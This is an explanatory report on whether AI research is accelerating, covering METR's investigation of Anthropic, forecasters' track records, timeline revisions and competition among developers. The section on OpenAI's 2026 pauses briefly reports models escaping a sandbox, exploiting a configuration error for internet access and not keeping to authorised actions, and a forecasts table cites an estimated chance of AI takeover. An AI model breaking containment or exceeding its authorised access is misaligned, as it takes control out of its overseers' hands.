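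The strongest evidence of a second acceleration comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which METR carried out from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

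The most precise figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years' progress, at the old pace, in one. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, on which recent progress depends more on mathematics. He considers Anthropic's the better guide to whether AI is speeding up AI research.

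METR had unusual access. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for models it had not released, with sample tasks
- records of how efficient its training methods had become
- figures for computing power and staff numbers
- the amount of code written across the company and in some research teams
- the money it spent on running its own agents
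- about fifteen interviews with important staff, which excluded some sensitive topics.

METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on whether unreleased models are counted. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier technical report on Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even thezvi, who thinks the acceleration is obvious, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump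 with Claude Mythos.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this figure very uncertain. If progress went from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI mostly helped as an assistant to human researchers, but METR saw some signs that agents would soon contribute more on their own.

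Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that causes other than AI were probably important to the acceleration in late 2025. This fits its report that Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic admitted that, of all its evidence, this was the hardest to substantiate publicly. If both accounts are right, AI went from causing little of the acceleration to causing most of it in less than a year. That would be remarkable, which is a reason for some caution about the 80% estimate of AI's share.

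Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for an experiment to run.

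Kwa (2026) made a more careful but still rough estimate of individual productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa used standard economic models to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the average researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, which is a strong assumption about code written by models. Kwa works at METR but presented the estimate as his own opinion, and he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

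METR found no sign that a lack of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of these possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. It also said that its main estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which could make overall progress look faster than it was. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the acceleration could become greater than METR estimated as AI takes over more of the research.

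Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's agreement with the company let it state its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but it conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

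Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it some reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress. But it had no obvious reason to want METR to criticize its August public risk report for understating the acceleration. METR's conclusion is probably right in direction, but the exact figure of 1.9 is much less certain, as METR itself says.

### Was Anthropic catching up, or spending more?

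Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in public data came from catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI's scores support this. In February 2024, Claude 3 Opus narrowly held the record. By September 2025, Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about 3 points behind GPT-5. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took the record again.

Anthropic's scores rose by about 13 points a year up to September 2025 and about 22 points a year afterwards. The record across all companies did not speed up. It rose by about 16 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and about 15 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. A company that has fallen behind can progress quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work, so its pace is little evidence of how fast a leading company can improve. The comparison is rough because it uses only a few models, whose scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points either way.

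But catching up can't explain gains that Anthropic made after it took the lead, which is why the three unreleased models matter so much. Anthropic finished training them in or after July 2026, when it already held the public record, and adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration. If the three models are released and score well above the 14-point trend on Epoch AI's index, the catching-up explanation will look weak. If they fall on the trend, METR's estimate will look like a product of Anthropic's slow earlier years or of the tasks in METR's index.

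The other objection is that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam attributes this finding to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis leaves open how much of the acceleration came from AI. The finding can be true even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, because developers also spend money on staff, data and computing power for experiments. They could have increased any of these more quickly while training compute grew at its old rate.

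The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude on its research, it is both spending more and using more AI. An economist might count this as an extra input, like hiring more people, while METR would count its results as acceleration due to AI. Separating the two would require knowing how much each extra dollar spent on agents sped up research, compared with a dollar spent on staff or experiments. METR saw some of the relevant data, including Anthropic's spending on agents, but the public version of its report leaves out most of the evidence.

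The cause of the faster pace affects how long it can last. If higher spending explains most of it, progress should slow when Anthropic can no longer increase its budget so quickly. If better models are making research cheaper, the pace could hold even with a steady budget, as the *AI 2027* scenario requires. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The most useful figure it could include is progress per dollar before and after October 2025.

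## How well forecasters predicted the gains

Forecasters predict when models will be able to do month-long tasks by extending a trend, and people have been forecasting AI this way for long enough to check the results. Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly models would improve on benchmarks, but *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic.

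### Three ways to make a forecast

The easiest way to forecast progress is to look at the best current model and imagine a somewhat better one. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, calls this zeroth-order forecasting in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). He thinks it leads people to underestimate progress in a fast-moving field, because they add only as much improvement as feels reasonable. He prefers first-order forecasting: measuring the past rate of progress, extending it, and then considering why it might change.

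GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025. Someone forecasting by intuition might have guessed 5 hours for August 2026. Extending the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues first reported gives about 10 hours, while extending the 3.6-month doubling time between o1 and GPT-5 gives about 30. Forecasters still have to decide which period's trend to extend, and in this case the faster trend gives a forecast three times as long.

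Other forecasters estimate how much developers will spend on training, how much compute the money will buy and how fast algorithms will improve, and then judge how much effective compute a given ability requires. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, built an influential model of this kind in 2020. The blogger Scott Alexander later reviewed it, and a reader quotes his findings in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithmic improvement multiplies effective compute by 3.7 at 30% a year and by 243 at 200%.

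Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a paper about an old image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. She had also said she was least sure of this input, though her model depended almost entirely on it.

Steinhardt used trends to project that language models in 2030 would probably be superhuman at some specific tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics. In November 2026 the magazine Mother Jones described the best models as already superhuman at mathematics. If so, his forecast for mathematics was hardly too bold, even though he was deliberately trying not to underestimate progress.

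### The MATH and MMLU contest

In 2021, Steinhardt ran a contest on the platform Hypermind for superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. He asked them how well models would do on two difficult benchmarks by June 2022. The benchmarks were MMLU, the set of exam questions, and MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives the results.

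| Benchmark | Best score before the contest | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters expected a gain of 13 points on MMLU, and the actual gain was 24. On MATH they expected a gain of 6 points, and the actual gain was 43. They also thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely, so their forecast was overconfident as well as too low. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower, although he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did.

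The low forecasts were partly understandable given earlier results. The researchers who built MATH had found that scores rose very slowly as models got larger, and they concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. That trend stopped being a useful guide when Google released Minerva, a model it had trained specially on mathematical text.

Steinhardt did much better the next time. In mid-2022 he forecast both scores for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The MATH result was close to his median forecast, since he had given a 41% chance to a lower score.

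The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same benchmarks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. Steinhardt judged that machine-learning researchers did reasonably well on them, while the superforecasters' predictions were again too low. Both groups underestimated training costs, predicting that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. A run that took 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would already have cost more than $180 million. According to a reader of the tournament's report, the experts had started with much higher estimates but lowered them after talking to the superforecasters.

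Surveys of researchers show errors in both directions, depending on the domain. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. Their forecasts were fairly accurate overall, but they expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in language. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the experts thought models were still years away from writing a high-school history essay.

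### Dates that moved later, then earlier

During 2025, forecasts of when AGI would arrive shifted to later dates. The presenter Rob Wiblin says in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he recorded a video explaining why many experts had become less bullish, but that opinion had begun to swing back by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view within two months.

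The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded and which produced *AI 2027*, made one of the larger changes. Its new model, released in December 2025 and described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The evidence at the time suggested lowering that estimate, but less than a year later the new estimate looked too cautious.

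Anthropic was more optimistic than almost any outside forecaster. It predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would exist by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt welcomed Anthropic's willingness to make a prediction but gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. With only a few months left, the predicted date will probably prove too early.

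Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were wrong in the other direction. On 14 January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours and a 20% chance of exceeding 40. The record was then about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up.

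Then METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra withdrew her forecast and said she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. This was a large change to make after one model, whose horizon was very uncertain. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 12 hours to about 82 in ten more months. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 32, which is within her original range. But she also had evidence from the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably.

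Cotra also argued that the time horizon might soon stop being a meaningful limit. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide between people, but a project that takes a team several years consists largely of smaller jobs. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage such a project while others did the smaller jobs. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. If it worked for many projects, though, the measured horizon could rise much faster than the agents' underlying ability.

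In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters told her this was too high, but after Claude Opus 4.6 came out she thought it was about right. In the autumn, METR found that AI was still mostly assisting human researchers at Anthropic, so it looks almost certain that full automation will not happen by the end of 2026, an outcome she had given a 90% chance.

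Greenblatt also raised his estimate in 2026 of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and that their successors did so again even after he had adjusted.

### Grading AI 2027

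Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. In 2021, when chatbots were almost unknown, he published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and much of it proved accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists its main errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted. He also expected a flood of AI-written propaganda, which did not arrive. Alexander, who wrote this assessment, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge, but the errors he lists are easy to check.

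*AI 2027* made more detailed predictions, which are easier to grade. In early 2026 its authors compared 15 numerical predictions about 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that progress overall had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including one that agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice.

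The 65% depends on how the authors weighted the predictions. If each counts equally, the average is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. The authors averaged within categories first because they care more about what models can do than about how many chips companies own. This is reasonable, though giving computing power more weight would have raised *AI 2027*'s score.

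*AI 2027* predicted that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take place 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, and after allowing for this they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

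The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure made the scenario look more accurate than it was. The figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as predicted. The loop in which AI improves AI depends on this speed-up, so the objection is serious. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction when the authors graded the scenario, and one of them replied to the blog that it had since risen above the prediction. This matters because revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, which benchmark scores don't.

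Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks that models could do by a factor of more than 100. This is less of a failure than it sounds, because *AI 2027* made its forecast in METR's units, which are based on how long tasks take newcomers, and had warned that real work might look quite different.

### The revisions of November 2026

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had again moved its dates earlier. Its milestone for coding is the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

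The project also looked for a better way to set the date than time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon full automation would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer to use how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They subtract one from this multiple and estimate how long the result takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, for instance, the next doubling makes them twice as fast and the one after that makes them three times as fast. The three forecasters said that their dates had hardly changed but that they felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

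METR published its report on Anthropic less than three months later. The AI Futures Project used it to calculate that Anthropic was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI. Even the most aggressive of the project's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though the same measure had been far behind a few months earlier. Either the effect of AI on research had grown extremely quickly, or at least one of these estimates was badly wrong.

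The new forecasts use two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than leading human experts at virtually every task, and could therefore automate all white-collar work. An AI could meet this second milestone before employers adopt it.

Before METR's report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median forecast was about 2030. Cotra and Paul Christiano also published new forecasts that month. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent a method developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. He explained his views in three lectures, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

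| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Much faster gains in capability | Likely within a year or two |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50%, with no date |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year on a "naive" extrapolation, with no probability |
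| thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Christiano's 50% figure is also conditional, and it concerns the danger from AI more than the pace of progress. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI could cause a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. The magazine calls this view an outlier even among people who work on AI safety.

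Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in models' judgement about which experiments to run gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of the August model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Such runs were rare and tend to be ones in which everything happens quickly. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

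In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra considers how much AI must be helping individual researchers if overall progress is now twice as fast. If better algorithms and more compute each contributed half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

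Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, which brings her estimate to about ten times. This is close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's informal staff polls, but far above Kwa's more cautious estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Each step in the calculation also enlarges any error in METR's original figure. If progress has actually sped up by much less than a factor of two, the case for a tenfold speed-up of researchers is much weaker.

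### How much depends on redacted evidence

Cotra based her article on the redacted public version of METR's report. Sceptics of her conclusion regard the missing evidence as a reason not to change their minds. Mother Jones quotes one who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible, since the company says AI may soon double its pace of progress. Cotra agrees that the public debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

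METR's published figures are too uncertain to show whether the gains exceeded Greenblatt's forecast. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR said it would not be surprised if progress had sped up by only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would be making progress about 1.24 times as fast, which is within Greenblatt's range. METR's central estimate, however, implies a speed-up far above that range.

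The missing evidence matters because it affects how much a forecaster should trust the investigators' report. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress by at least 1.7 times, and that investigators would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because the tests were misleading. If they report one, the forecaster should raise the estimate to about 18%. If the false-report rate were only 2%, the estimate should rise to about 63%. Both false-report rates are invented, and outsiders would need the redacted material to judge which is closer to the truth.

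OpenAI's research, published later in November, supports the sceptics. According to Mother Jones, it contained richer data than METR's report and found only a small increase in the pace of OpenAI's progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Many of the company's staff were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, so the models were clearly useful to them. OpenAI may be behind Anthropic in automating research, but a feedback loop that appears at one leading company and barely at another is weak evidence for a general forecast.

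The forecasters who changed their minds are also not independent of one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article before she published it, Cotra works at METR, and she and Christiano are married. Their revisions may still be right, but they should count as several interpretations of the same evidence, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

thezvi criticises them from the other side. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, so people who changed their forecasts because of METR should have done it earlier. He thinks the new dates are an improvement on the old ones but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when it is only a possibility.

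### What to expect by the end of 2029

Forecasters missed benchmark scores by the most when the pace of progress changed, as it did with Minerva in 2022 and seemed to with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Those who extend the current trend will probably do well until the pace changes again, and badly after that. Most surprises so far have been scores above the forecast, so a reasonable central guess is that the current trend will continue, with a range that extends somewhat further above it than below. Ord's argument about the cost of reinforcement learning is the best reason to keep the range wide below the trend too.

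Forecasts of when AI research will be automated have a much worse record. The AI Futures Project moved its date from 2027 to around 2029 or later, then back to 2027, in about nineteen months. The 2025 grade supports the view that its scenario was too fast, but one disputed measurement in November reversed that verdict on the most important part of the scenario. Readers therefore can't safely correct the project's next forecast by adding a fixed delay. Ord expresses even more doubt, with an 80% range for AGI of 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*.

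Such a wide range is hard to plan with, but it can be narrowed a little for the next three years. A sensible estimate of the chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 is probably higher than Greenblatt's earlier figure of just under 30%, because METR's report is some evidence of faster progress. It is probably lower than the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 would imply on its own. If the leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and there has been no deliberate slowdown, the project's forecast will have been too early for a second time.

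## What changed when many companies had capable models

For most of 2023, no other developer had a model as good as OpenAI's best. By the summer of 2026, ten developers had models at least as good as GPT-5. People who expect work to change quickly often cite the spread of capable models as well as how fast the best model is improving, because an employer who can buy similar models from ten suppliers doesn't depend on one company's prices or decisions. The spread has made models cheaper and progress harder to stop, but it is much weaker evidence that work will change suddenly.

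### From one leader to ten developers

GPT-4 held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly surpassed it in February 2024, and by the end of that year eight other developers had matched GPT-4. Nine other developers matched GPT-5 within a year.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026. The last column converts each developer's gap into months, based on the record's rise of 14 points a year since late 2024.

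| Developer | Months to match GPT-4 | Months to match GPT-5 | Best score | Months behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 6 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | – | – | 161.7 | 1 |
| Moonshot | no early model | 8 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | 14 | 3 | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 18 | 9 | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | 21 | 6 | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 12 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | 16 | 8 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Mistral | 16 | not yet | 142.5 | 17 |

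The scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. Mistral, a French company, kept up in 2024 and has since fallen far behind. Google's gap is out of date. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* credits its Gemini 4 models with setting the standard in the autumn, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Later that month the two models at the top of the index were Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

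The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times after GPT-4 lost it, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. The count includes changes between models from the same company. On Epoch AI's scores, eight of the 17 changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. OpenAI held the lead for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. Google held it twice in that period, for 16 days and then for 23.

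Some of the changes in record holder also depend on score differences too small to trust. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, but another edition of Epoch AI's scores puts GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead.

Open-weight models have stayed fairly close behind. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* puts their average lag in early 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Four months may be too low. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap takes about seven months to close, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the first open-weight models to match GPT-5, came out more than eight months after it. Heavier tuning of open-weight models to well-known tests may also hide part of the gap.

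### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023, a memo by a Google researcher leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. The researcher argued that volunteers were improving Meta's LLaMA models quickly and at tiny cost, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

The memo overstated how good the open models of the time were. LLaMA-65B scored 16 points below GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Academics had made Vicuna-13B, a popular chatbot, by training a smaller LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT. It scored 32 points below GPT-4. Vicuna wrote fluent answers, and a short conversation did not reveal how much less it could do than GPT-4.

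The memo did better as a forecast, since no company has been able to keep a given level of ability to itself for long. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, matched GPT-4 sixteen months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

But the memo was wrong about who would catch up and what customers would pay. Llama 3.1 405B came from one of the world's richest companies rather than from volunteers using laptops. Customers still pay $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, although they can download weaker models for free. The leading companies are a few months ahead and have to keep spending to stay there. Epoch AI similarly concludes that a company can't profit for long from a fixed level of ability, so it has to keep improving its models or offer better services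 around them.

### Ten developers are fewer than ten independent tests

If several teams reach the same level, the method probably doesn't depend on one team's secret or on luck. Reasoning models are the best example. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method or showing users the model's full reasoning. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released reasoning models too. DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than OpenAI's September previews and 3 points lower than the full o1.

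However, these teams had a lot of help from one another. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, later co-founded Anthropic. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before she founded Thinking Machines, another developer that has matched GPT-5. Even when a company publishes no details, releasing a model shows its rivals that the approach works.

Developers can also train a model on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic regards unauthorised distillation of Claude as illicit and has been defending its models against it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Catching up this way doesn't show that a company could have built a similar model alone.

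If nine measurements each have a correlation of 0.5 with the others, a standard formula shows that their average is only about as precise as the average of 1.8 independent measurements. Nobody knows the right correlation for AI companies, but nine companies that followed others provide much less evidence than nine separate discoveries would.

Forecasters have reason to care whether a company copied its model, even if employers don't as long as the model does the work. Companies that use the same method will tend to meet the same obstacles. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to scale up, having ten developers instead of one won't prevent a slowdown.

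The method isn't easy to carry out, either. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025. Ten days later, OpenAI released o3, which scored 147. Meta had plenty of money and chips, but it needed another year to produce a model that matched GPT-5.

### Whether competition speeds progress

The record did not move while GPT-4 led alone, and Claude 3 Opus then raised it by only 0.3 points. It has risen far faster since rivals caught up. Competition may have sped up progress, but the arrival of reasoning models in the same period explains the change at least as well.

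Between 2024 and 2025, rivals took the record from OpenAI four times, and OpenAI regained it after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days. Developers need months to train and test a major new model, so most of the models that regained the record must have been well under way before OpenAI lost it. Competition probably led OpenAI to release them sooner, but there is little sign that it sped up the research much.

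Competition also attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. But it wastes some of that money, since nine companies each paid to reach a level that OpenAI had already reached, and it gives researchers a reason to keep useful findings secret. It is hard to say whether the total effect on the pace of research is large.

There is better evidence that having many companies protects progress from the failure of any one of them. If every OpenAI model were removed from Epoch AI's table from September 2024 onwards, the record would at times be lower, but never by more than 7.5 points, or about six months' progress. By June 2026 it would be unchanged, because Anthropic held it. This exercise overstates the other companies' independence, since they learned from OpenAI's models. Even so, losing the leading company would probably have delayed progress by months rather than years.

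### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's voluntary slowdown was a small real-world test. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

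OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, therefore remained OpenAI's best public model while its rivals released theirs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the three.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
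|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 65.5% | 61.2% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 68.1% | 64.8% | 74.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 79.5% | 81.5% | 89.3% |

Anthropic chose the tests, which may favor its own model, but the table also shows Google ahead on business workflows. The best public scores rose on all four tests without a new release from OpenAI. OpenAI was back near the top of the index by late November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

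Other companies therefore kept advancing the frontier, as one would expect once capable models had spread. But this was a weak test, because the September pause lasted less than two weeks and Google and Anthropic had presumably done most of the work on their autumn models before it began. A year-long pause would be a much better test, particularly of whether rivals would keep going at the same speed with no leader to follow, but the result would be harder to interpret if they chose to pause too.

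### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

Competition should also lower prices. The cost of a given level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but better algorithms and chips would have cut costs even without rivals. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 at a third of GPT-4's price for input and half its price for output, months before any other company matched GPT-4.

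Rivals make it harder for a company to keep such savings for itself. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for the weaker Fable 5.1. It made this 20% cut soon after Google released its Gemini 4 models.

The price of the best model has fallen much less than the price of a given ability. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens when it came out. Fable 5.2, released more than three and a half years later, costs $40, only a third less. It may also use far more tokens, so a finished task can cost more even though each token costs less. For example, if GPT-4 used 500 tokens to answer a question and Fable 5.2 used 20,000, the price would rise from 3 cents to 80 cents. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, but using 25% more tokens would cancel that saving.

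Large jobs done by many agents can cost far more. According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system for an Anthropic engineer by coordinating over 1,000 subagents for eight days. If each subagent wrote 100,000 tokens a day, the output alone would cost $32,000, though a team of programmers would probably charge more. The high cost fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that progress at the frontier relies on more expensive models.

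Lower prices speed adoption only if price is holding an employer back. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on automating its invoices, of which $10,000 goes to the model's developer and the rest to software, training and checking. Halving the developer's price saves the firm 5%. A price cut would matter much more to a business that wants to run a model on millions of short customer messages.

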